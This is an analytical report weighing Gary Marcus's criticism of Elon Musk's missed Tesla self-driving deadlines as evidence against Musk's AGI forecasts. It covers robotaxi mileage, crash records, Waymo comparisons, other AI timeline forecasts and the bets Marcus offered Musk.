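# Gary Marcus against Elon Musk's self-driving and AGI timeline promises

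## Musk's self-driving promises and what Tesla delivered

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of the methods behind current AI. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has been predicting dates for self-driving cars for more than a decade, and has also predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). This report uses Marcus's definition of AGI, which is AI as flexible, general, resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. The two men disagree about how soon AGI will come and how far anyone should trust Musk's dates. Since 2022 Marcus has argued that the missed driving dates are a reason to doubt the AGI ones, and he has publicly offered Musk bets, none of which Musk has answered. Tesla missed its self-driving dates for years, but as of December 2026 it runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities.

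### What the levels of automation mean

The standard scale of driving automation, SAE J3016, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time and take over when the system errs. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set areas and conditions. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, explains that the system must handle the entire driving task there without relying on a human, including coming to a safe stop when something goes wrong. Level 5 removes the limits on area and conditions. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) counts only Levels 4 and 5 as "unsupervised", because Level 3 requires a person in the driver's seat who is ready to take control.

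Tesla has two products on this scale. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is software for customers' cars. It is a Level 2 system, so the owner must watch and be ready to take over. Robotaxi is Tesla's taxi service, whose cars carry paying passengers and are meant to need no human driver, which would make them Level 4. The robotaxis run a modified version of FSD, so progress on one is relevant to the other. But the taxi service is the easier problem, because Tesla picks the streets and hours, maintains the cars, and keeps staff on hand who can take over remotely, while a private car goes wherever its owner wants.

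Musk used to set the bar for self-driving above Level 4. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi launch is a dangerous game of smoke and mirrors* (2025) quotes one of his past remarks against him: "If you need a geofence area, you don't have real self-driving." A geofence is a map boundary outside which the car will not drive itself, and every driverless Tesla now on the road operates inside one.

### The promises and their deadlines

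Musk's early promises were about cars that people would own. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In January 2016 he tweeted that within two years an owner would be able to call a car from the other side of the country, and that it would charge itself along the way. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes the tweet from a reader's comment. Later in 2016 he described a planned demonstration in which a car would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York and then park itself. He said he felt "pretty good about this goal". According to Electrek, he also told buyers of FSD they would be able to "go to sleep" at the wheel and wake up in another city.

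In April 2019, Musk told investors to expect more than a million robotaxis in 2020. Most would be cars that customers already owned, which a software update would turn into taxis that earned money for their owners. A million robotaxis in operation was still among the goals in the pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

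Musk made his latest promise on 3 December 2026, when he told shareholders near Austin that he was 99% confident Tesla's unsupervised systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He said he would be "shocked" if they did not, according to a German wire report (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Musk*).

| When | What Musk promised | Deadline | Where he said it, or who quotes it | Outcome by early December 2026 |
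|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Press interview | Missed. Customers' cars are still at Level 2 |
| January 2016 | Owners can "summon your car from across the country" | January 2018 | CleanTechnica | Missed, and still not possible |
| 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch, including the charger" | End of 2017 | Electrek | Missed. A crossing some nine years later apparently had people doing the charging |
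| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla investor event | Missed. The fleet is about 1,300 |
| Early 2025 | Robotaxi service in Austin | June 2025 | Electrek | Opened that month with an employee in each car; rides without one began in January 2026 |
| April 2025 | "Millions" of Teslas driving fully autonomously | Second half of 2026 | Tesla earnings call | Under a month left, with about 1,300 robotaxis and no unsupervised customer cars |
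| July 2025 | Ride-hailing for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | CleanTechnica | Missed. A year later the driverless service covers parts of eight cities |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving "everywhere on Earth" | End of 2027 | Ehsan | Not yet due |

On Tesla's earnings call in July 2023, Musk admitted the pattern, calling himself "the boy who cried FSD", and explained why his predictions had been too early. He said each new version of the software improves quickly at first, which makes the goal look near to anyone who extrapolates from those gains. Then progress flattens out, and the engineers have to start again with a new approach. This explains fairly well why his errors always run in the same direction, without assuming bad faith. It should also have led him to add years to his next estimate, but on the same call he said he thought the cars would be better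 than human drivers by the end of 2023.

Musk usually hedges. CleanTechnica relays a reader's question about how many years to add when he says "fairly confident", "quite confident" or "probably". One failed "probably" proves very little about a forecaster, but all four promises in the table from before 2025 failed, and the shortest delay is already almost six years.

### The taxi service, June 2025 to December 2026

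Tesla opened its service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with a fleet of 10 to 12 Model Y cars, inviting selected customers to ride. The most important detail for judging the promise is that the service launched with safety monitors, as S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* (2025) reports. These are Tesla employees who ride along and can intervene. In the test cars seen before the launch, the employee sat in the front passenger seat, watched the road and had a switch to stop the car. Musk had said beforehand that the cars would stay inside a geofence and route around any intersection Tesla was not highly confident about.

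Tesla partly met the June 2025 deadline. Paying passengers rode in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but a person whose job was to prevent accidents sat in the front passenger seat.

Tesla began removing the monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, but at first this changed little. By late July the cars had covered 380,000 miles without a monitor, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. That averages under 15,000 miles a week over six months, for a service that by then ran in six cities in two states. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet as a whole now seemed to be running without monitors.

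After that the fleet began adding miles faster. On 3 September Tesla announced that it had reached one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), so the fleet had driven well over half of them in about six weeks. On the same day Tesla put its first Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. By the end of September the fleet had driven nearly two million driverless miles, and in its best week up to mid-October it drove 558,000.

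*Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla's Robotaxi service kept to low-speed routes, largely stayed off highways and covered small parts of most of its cities. Every car in the San Francisco Bay Area has a human driver, because going further would require Tesla to give data to California's motor vehicle department, which Lambert says it does not want to do.

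By early December Tesla was reporting service in eight cities in Texas and Florida, with Las Vegas and Arizona next, according to *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 财闻. Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas and were due in Miami on 10 December. Kothari puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, a figure from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that uses public and crowd-sourced data. It is less certain how many of them carry passengers on a given day. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla had registered that many by late November, 285 of them in a single day, while riders had logged only 518.

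Tesla also announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed "10 million autonomous miles". The figure may include miles with a human supervisor aboard, but Kothari could not tell whether it does. A CleanTechnica reader had predicted such an announcement and said that most of the miles would come from about 500 Bay Area cars with human drivers. The 财闻 account of Tesla's safety report, however, describes all ten million as driverless. For that to be right, the fleet would have had to drive about eight million miles in the nine weeks after September, or nearly 900,000 a week. That is about 60% above its best week to mid-October, which is possible if the autumn's growth continued. Because it is unclear whether the total includes supervised miles, the weekly driverless figures are safer to use.

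Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, is the obvious yardstick. In October Musk declared that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after a chart showed Tesla ahead in Austin. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, took the chart apart. Tesla's 438,000 Austin miles came from the week ending 18 October, its best so far. Waymo's 406,000 was a weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Nationally the comparison goes heavily the other way:

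| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles per week, all cities | 558,000 (best week to mid-October 2026) | 3.9 million (average, second quarter of 2026) |
| Driverless miles per week, Austin | 438,000 (week ending 18 October) | 406,000 (average, second quarter of 2026) |
| Total driverless miles | Nearly 2 million (through September) | 271.3 million (2020 to June 2026) |

Waymo drove seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, and Tesla's figure is four months more recent. Waymo drove more miles a week in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its whole network. But Tesla's service grew quickly, from an average of under 15,000 driverless miles a week in the first half of the year to more than half a million by October. Someone who judged Tesla only by its record up to July would have badly underestimated its autumn mileage.

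### Crashes and the regulator

Early safety figures were poor. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by February in roughly 800,000 Austin miles, nearly all driven with a monitor aboard. Tesla's own benchmark for the average American driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, implies about four crashes over that distance. An estimate based on guidelines from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, implies fewer than two. Both comparisons probably make human drivers look safer than they are, because Tesla's filings include incidents that few drivers would report, such as contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph.

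For the driverless cars alone, Motorhead finds 24 crashes in NHTSA's data through September: three a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. Measured against Tesla's mileage, the crash rate appears to have fallen, although the newsletter treats the jump in crashes as a sign of worsening safety. The nine crashes up to July came in about 380,000 miles, or one every 42,000, while the fifteen in August and September came in roughly 1.6 million, or one every 107,000. With so few crashes neither rate is firm, but they don't show the driverless fleet getting more dangerous per mile.

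Tesla's public statements are harder to reconcile with the filings. In July its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, claimed "zero notable incidents" over the first 380,000 miles, a period in which the company reported about nine driverless crashes. Most of those crashes may well have been trivial. In December Tesla claimed no injuries between 22 January and 18 October, but Motorhead finds that a driverless crash in that period put someone in hospital.

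More tellingly, the newsletter reports that in five crashes since the service began, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely when it hit something. Three of these crashes happened after the monitors started to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the employee took control. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes such a case. Motorhead concedes that this does not disqualify Tesla from Level 4, and the cars did mostly stop safely, as the standard requires. But the crashes show that some trips still depend on a remote human driver.

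NHTSA had logged eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved test versions with steering wheels and human supervisors. Most happened at walking pace, though one was at 53 mph.

NHTSA has opened two inquiries and has not announced a finding in either. The first began on the day the Cybercab entered service. Tesla certifies that the car meets all the federal safety standards that apply to it. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit of the data behind that certification, including how far it relies on Tesla's judgment that certain standards do not apply to a car without pedals, mirrors or a steering wheel. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety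 Standards* that the public version of the reply contains no information. The second inquiry, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), follows a petition based on three video clips, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant it.

### Customers' own cars

No customer's Tesla is allowed to drive unsupervised yet. On the 21 October 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date for this to change, and said owners would first add their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet. As Lambert points out, an owner's car would then drive itself only where Robotaxi already operates. This would fall well short of letting owners sleep through a trip to another city.

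Older cars may get even less. Tesla had promised unsupervised driving for every vehicle it built from 2016 on, and many of those have the HW3 computer. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that shareholders voted a question about upgrading these cars into the top five for the October call, and Tesla skipped it. Owners have also not received the income they were supposed to earn from their cars. Dow (2026) complained in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* that Tesla began looking for buyers of whole Cybercab fleets in September while people who had paid for FSD still had no way to put their cars to work.

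It is hard for outsiders to tell how close the supervised software is to driving without supervision, because Tesla publishes no figures on how often drivers take over. Fortune (2025) reported that data collected by volunteers in mid-2025 showed a critical disengagement, a takeover to avoid danger, about every 340 miles. FSD has improved since then and is now approved in nine EU countries, always with a supervising driver. If the human standard is one crash every 229,000 miles, and if every critical disengagement prevented a crash, an unsupervised car would have to do hundreds of times better than the mid-2025 figure. The true gap was smaller, because many of those takeovers surely did not prevent a crash.

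Tesla also plans to sell Cybercabs to individuals by the end of 2026, for about $30,000 plus about $300 a month. Buyers would own an unsupervised car but couldn't use it outside the geofence. At the December meeting, Musk said Tesla was "a little bit slow on selling Cybercab" because the car has no controls, and that he expected the company to keep most of the fleet.

### Kept late, unmet, or too vague

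Tesla has kept one promise, though late, by starting a driverless taxi service in Austin. It was seven months late if measured by the first rides without a monitor, and about fourteen if measured by when the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without one. That is a short delay compared with those on Musk's other promises, but this was also his narrowest promise, a service in part of one city that he chose himself. The 2019 forecast also deserves a little credit because Tesla robotaxis do now exist, although they arrived six years after the forecast date and number roughly a thousandth of what he predicted.

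Tesla has kept none of Musk's promises about privately owned cars: complete autonomy, summoning a car from across the country, a drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls, and taxi income for owners. It also hasn't delivered ride-hailing for half the US population. The deadline for "millions" of autonomous Teslas is 31 December 2026, and the fleet figures give no reason to expect even ten thousand by then.

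Two of Musk's forecasts are too loosely worded to judge. He named no measure for "better than human", his 2023 forecast, and Tesla can already cite its own crash statistics to say that supervised FSD meets it. His new promise for 2027, that the software will "work" everywhere on Earth, could mean only that it copes with the roads, while most countries still forbid anyone to use it without a driver. Ehsan notes that this forecast is Musk's own and separate from any regulator's approval. Elluswamy's forecast that customers' cars will be carrying passengers unsupervised inside the Robotaxi zones by the end of June 2027 is easier to check.

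## Why Marcus takes the driving record as evidence about AGI

Marcus uses Tesla's missed dates to support three claims about AGI, often without distinguishing them: that Musk is a poor forecaster, that driving exposed a weakness in how current AI learns, and that Musk profits from naming early dates. Each claim needs its own test, because any of them could be true while the others were false. Even if Musk is a poor forecaster, for example, AGI could still arrive in 2027.

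### Musk's record as a forecaster

On 30 May 2022, Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. The next day, Marcus called Musk's record on dates "spotty" in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He wrote that Musk had said in 2015 that self-driving cars were two years away, and had said much the same every year since.

The record roughly supports Marcus. In 2017, for example, Musk said people would be able to sleep in their self-driving Teslas in about two years, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls in his May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*. From 2015 to 2023, Musk never predicted that the goal was more than about two years away.

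This pattern is more damaging than a string of ordinary misses. If Musk says "two years" whether the real wait is two years or ten, a listener learns almost nothing about the wait from his prediction. On that reading, correcting his AGI dates is pointless, and anyone who wants a date needs other evidence.

In the same letter, Marcus gave an absolute guarantee that Tesla would not ship Level 5 cars that year or the next. He was right, and Tesla still has not shipped them, as its driverless cars remain confined to geofences. But Level 5 is the hardest level to reach, which made it the safest one to bet against. The result shows how far off Musk was, but it is only weak evidence that Marcus is good at predicting dates.

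### Multiplying by five

A less drastic response is to use Musk's timelines but assume they will take longer than he says. In December 2015 he said self-driving was two years away. Tesla gave its first taxi rides without an employee in the car in January 2026, just over ten years later, so the wait was about five times as long as he predicted.

In his latest AI forecast, posted on 31 August 2026, Musk said that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) quotes and disputes this claim in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. The table adjusts this forecast and the one from 2022 in two ways. One multiplies the wait by the factor of five, and the other adds eight years, which is how late the 2015 promise was.

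| Musk's forecast | Wait he implied | Date if the wait is five times as long | Date if it comes eight years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026: AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | 16 months | 2033 | 2035 |
| May 2022: AGI by 2029 | About 6½ to 7½ years | 2055 to 2060 | 2037 |

Multiplication puts the two dates more than twenty years apart because it stretches a long forecast far more than a short one. The newer forecast leaves out physical work, but that difference doesn't cause the gap. Adding eight years instead puts the dates within two years of each other. Musk's record doesn't show which rule is right, because both are based on a single promise.

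Even that promise is hard to measure. Musk spoke in 2015 of complete autonomy, and Tesla has delivered taxis that drive themselves in parts of some cities. By his original wording, the promise is still unmet, and the ratio of actual to promised time is still growing. His early 2025 promise of a taxi service in Austin by June took only two or three times as long as he said, if the first rides without a monitor count as keeping it.

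The factor also reflects both Musk's optimism and the difficulty of driving. Other people in the field were too optimistic as well. Brooks mentions Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's self-driving project, who had hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. Some of the delay therefore comes from the difficulty of driving, and AI in general may not face the same delay.

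Recent AI forecasts have slipped much less. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been only a little too early. The progress they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which described a very fast path to superhuman AI. They found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised that figure to about 75%. At those rates, progress takes about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as predicted.

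Applying Todd's range to Musk's 16 months gives a date between the end of 2027 and August 2030, and applying the *AI 2027* figures gives the middle or autumn of 2028. Musk may well be less accurate than these forecasters. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus counts that as a miss. It is only one miss, but it is more direct evidence about Musk's AI dates than anything Tesla did.

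All these calculations assume that the promised technology eventually arrives. A missed date shows that the date was wrong, but even many missed dates can't show that the technology will never arrive. In late 2025, a critic could have pointed to ten years of failed promises about driverless Teslas, weeks before the first passengers rode in one without an employee on board.

Marcus does not say these problems will never be solved. In the 2022 letter he wrote that he did not consider rare situations a "literally unsolvable problem". In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, an interview with the website Edge, Marcus (2016) said that driverless cars and similar problems could all be solved eventually. He left open whether that would take ten years (until May 2026) or fifty.

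### Why rare situations matter

In the Edge interview, Marcus also gave his first long explanation of what he thinks is wrong with the technology. Developers train a learning system on a set of examples and test it on similar ones, so nothing guarantees how it will behave in a situation unlike those it trained on. He said driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything they hadn't seen before. A person who has seen few parades can still see a street full of people and decide to stop and wait, but a car might not recognise the crowd as people.

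How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake can do. One bad book in four recommendations does little harm, but a self-driving car has to be right almost every time.

A example with invented numbers shows why the problem is so easy to underrate. Suppose there are a thousand odd situations, and a car encounters each of them once in ten million miles on average. It will then encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles, but a fleet that has driven a million miles will have encountered fewer than a hundred different ones. Its engineers will see cars that handle nearly everything, and they will have no data on most of the situations that could still cause a failure.

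In the 2022 letter, Marcus argued that plentiful data on everyday situations gives forecasters a "misleading impression" of how close the goal is. Musk's 2023 explanation, that early gains from each new version had made the goal look near, closely fits this argument. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo, a competitor, similarly calls the attempt to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", though Waymo has a commercial reason to criticize Tesla's approach.

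Marcus treats self-driving cars as evidence about AGI because, he argues, more complicated fields contain more rare situations. In his 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he expected the same trouble in medicine, virtual assistants and household robots. He had told Musk the year before that roads look much alike from town to town, whereas every home is different and has its own dangers. By that reasoning, AI that struggles on roads should struggle more in homes.

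Brooks had made a stricter version of the argument in 2019. He reasoned that a system with human-level general intelligence could certainly drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before self-driving does. Urmson was by then saying that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to become fully part of traffic, and Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least as far away. The logic is sound, but it only limits how early AGI could arrive, and that limit ends once cars can drive themselves. It has partly gone already, since Level 4 taxis are in service but Level 5 has not been achieved.

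If failures in driving are evidence against early AGI, successes must be at least slight evidence for it. Marcus can reply that the two are unequal, because failing at an easy task reveals more than passing it. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he had already described "driving on extremely well-mapped roads" as a problem that engineers could solve narrowly, without getting appreciably closer to common sense. That position is consistent, but it weakens his evidence, because the more narrowly engineered driving is, the less Tesla's delays reveal about general intelligence.

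### Waymo as a test

Tesla's driverless fleet is too new to show how well a mature system copes with rare situations, so Waymo's is a better test. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may reflect a different system.

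An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports a weaker result in Austin. Marcus warned in 2016 that a system might not carry over well from one city to another, although Austin's weaker result could have many causes.

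These figures count against his practical advice. In the 2023 essay he attacked California's decision to let Waymo and its rival Cruise operate around the clock across San Francisco, and called expansion without a proper solution to edge cases "insane". The warning was apt for Cruise, since one of its cars later dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo went on to give more than half a million rides a week, with far fewer injuries than human drivers would probably have caused.

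On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo says the incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and its city service continued.

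Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and a round of fixes, and Waymo had begun bringing freeway rides back in late July. Roadworks are common, and the cars failed in them repeatedly even though Waymo's engineers knew about the problem and had tried to correct it. In the 2022 letter, Marcus compared this kind of work to whack-a-mole, in which solving one problem often creates another. The comparison fits the freeway incidents only in part, because the original problem came back.

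Waymo may not have answered Marcus at all, since it relies on detailed maps, extra sensors and remote staff. In *Elon Musk thinks we’re close to solving AI*, Marcus (2023) called lidar, which measures distance with laser light, a "crutch" that driverless cars need because they lack human-like intelligence. A reader commenting on his newsletter quotes him as describing Waymo as running in "a few extremely well-mapped cities with mostly very good weather". Marcus also argued in 2023 that a car with a human watching from afar is not truly self-driving. Reimer largely agrees and prefers the term "highly automated".

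None of this matters much for road safety. A passenger who arrives unhurt has no reason to care whether the car relied on lidar or common sense, and remote staff who respond to a car's requests for help are not driving it. Waymo has shown that engineers can make driverless cars safer than people in ordinary city traffic. Tesla's robotaxis have also weakened the claim about lidar by driving without it, though only inside their geofences.

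Marcus's argument mostly holds for general intelligence. Maps and remote advisers make up for what the car can't work out by itself, but these aids are built for driving, and no company can map every kitchen in advance. People do build aids for other kinds of work, and an AI system that relies on them might do most jobs well without ever reasoning as a person does. But Marcus's definition of AGI requires human-level flexibility and reliability, so such a system would qualify only if it could also cope without the aids.

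### Who gains from early dates

Marcus's simplest argument is about motive. In his September 2026 post, he complains that Musk's predictions miss "invariably" in the direction that helps his share price, that Musk postpones the dates without saying so, and that reporters repeat the new dates without checking the old ones. His example is the technology news site The Information, which had just reported Musk's forecasts about humanoid robots without trying to evaluate them. He credits a few journalists with doing better, including Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, who challenged Musk in an interview.

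Musk's motive is a reason to put little weight on his confidence, and he loses nothing if he is confident and wrong. A bet would change that, which is one reason Marcus's offers to bet matter. The motive doesn't show that a forecast is wrong, since people sometimes profit from telling the truth, or that Musk is insincere, since his own account of his errors explains them without bad faith.

Marcus extends the complaint to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but the evidence there is against him. If self-interest were the main source of error, company leaders should have made much worse forecasts than outsiders. Todd found that the leaders' forecasts were slightly too early, while those of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were much too late.

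### Forecasts that owe nothing to Musk

Musk's record is not evidence against forecasters who never relied on him. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Musk made a similar prediction for the same date but gave no odds.

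Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for most of the gain. They then extended several trends separately. One, researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, points to mid-2028. Another, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, points to late 2027.

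Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead also revise their forecasts publicly, which Marcus says Musk fails to do. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates for automated programming more than a year earlier and listed the reasons, including new test results and a faster trend.

Marcus could answer that these methods are less independent than they look. Several draw on figures from a single company that sells AI, and the forecasters warn that researchers' reports may be too optimistic. He could add that Musk went wrong about cars by extending a trend. That objection has some force, because a measured trend can flatten just as perceived progress can. But it applies to this particular reasoning, which has to be challenged on its merits rather than by pointing to Tesla's history.

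Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 2039.

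The panel's answer is much closer to Marcus's position than to Musk's, but it came before the AI successes of the summer and autumn and before METR's estimate. Forecasters of this kind have a mixed recent record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that they did reasonably well on 2025, when their median forecast for a hard mathematics benchmark was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Over the longer period that Todd scored, most predicted slower progress than occurred.

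### Work that can be retried

Driving may also be a poor guide to the kind of AI that Musk is now predicting. A car gets one attempt at each junction, and a bad mistake may kill someone. Musk's August claim covers only digital work, where a program that fails its tests can be rewritten many times and a failure often wastes only computing time.

Marcus himself gave the reasoning behind this reply in the 2016 interview. He said an AI system could master Atari games long before a robot could run a household because it could replay the games endlessly at almost no expense and had only 18 possible moves at any moment. Nobody can let a household robot learn from mistakes such as putting the cat in the dishwasher. By the same logic, AI should advance fastest where a system can retry at little expense and a computer can check the answer.

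Mathematics fits that description, and there progress has come sooner than forecast. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which its AI agents had found. If a forecaster's record matters, so does Marcus's dismissal of a 2025 forecast of such progress as "pure fantasy".

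Marcus's best answer is that much digital work can't be checked automatically. A computer can verify a proof, but it can't verify a diagnosis or a legal opinion in the same way, and retrying helps only if someone notices that the first attempt was wrong. In September he gave AI's fabrication of information as his first example of an error that machines still make and people mostly don't. Some digital mistakes are also as irreversible as a crash. A payment sent to the wrong account may never be recovered, and a patient may act on bad advice before anyone reviews it.

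## Musk's AGI dates and the bets Marcus offered

Musk has made at least seven dated forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI since May 2022. Some are about intellect, one covers everything a person can do, and one leaves out physical work. His confidence ranges from "possibly" to "for sure". Marcus answered four of the forecasts by offering a bet or repeating an earlier offer.

### The 2029 forecast and the five tests

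Musk's first forecast was among his more cautious. He wrote to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that 2029 "feels like a pivotal year", and added, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." He didn't define AGI or give a probability. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes the post and expresses doubt that any serious person in AI, other than investors, would agree with it.

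The next day Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and defined AGI as AI with human-level flexibility, generality, resourcefulness and reliability. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who coined the term in its current sense, said he was happy with that. But two people could argue for years about whether a machine is "flexible", so Marcus turned the definition into five tests, adapted from work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

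1. watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what their conflicts and motivations are;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations, going beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a non-expert user, without just gluing together existing libraries;
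5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and formalise them, which means turning them from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI passed at least three of the tests, and Marcus would win otherwise. Only the cooking test required a robot, so Musk could have won without one.

In June 2024 Marcus added a note that a single system must pass the three tests, since three separate systems would "obviously not count as general". That follows from his definition, but it made the bet harder for Musk to win two years after Marcus offered it. Marcus broke no agreement, because Musk had never accepted. Still, anyone scoring the challenge has to choose a version, because three specialised programs could win only under the original wording.

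Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and academic, matched Marcus's stake within hours, and others brought the total to $500,000 by 3 June. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its site for long-term wagers, which already carried one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022), Wadhwa and Marcus also report that Ben Goertzel, who had worked on AGI for decades, thought the tests would mark real progress.

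Marcus told VentureBeat (2022) that he would welcome a public debate "with or without cash on the line". He also said that things might change in fifty or even twenty years, which means roughly 2042 at the earliest.

### Two stronger claims in 2024

On 8 April 2024, in an interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Musk brought his date forward by about four years. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". The Reuters account in HeraldLIVE, *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024), has a looser version from the same interview: "probably next year, within two years". Marcus has always held him to the end of 2025, though the looser version gave him until April 2026.

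Marcus offered to bet $1 million that it would not happen by the end of 2025. Moments later, Damion Hankejh, an investor, proposed raising the bet to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

The 2024 bet was far easier for Marcus to win than the 2022 one, in which Musk needed AI to pass three of five tests. As Marcus read the 2024 claim, AI had to match the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, so a single counterexample would win him the bet. He thought there might be thousands or millions of them, and listed 14 tasks that he didn't expect AI to be able to do soon. Half were physical, such as babysitting and riding a mountain bike through a forest, and may not count as intellectual work. But he didn't need them, because the list also included writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

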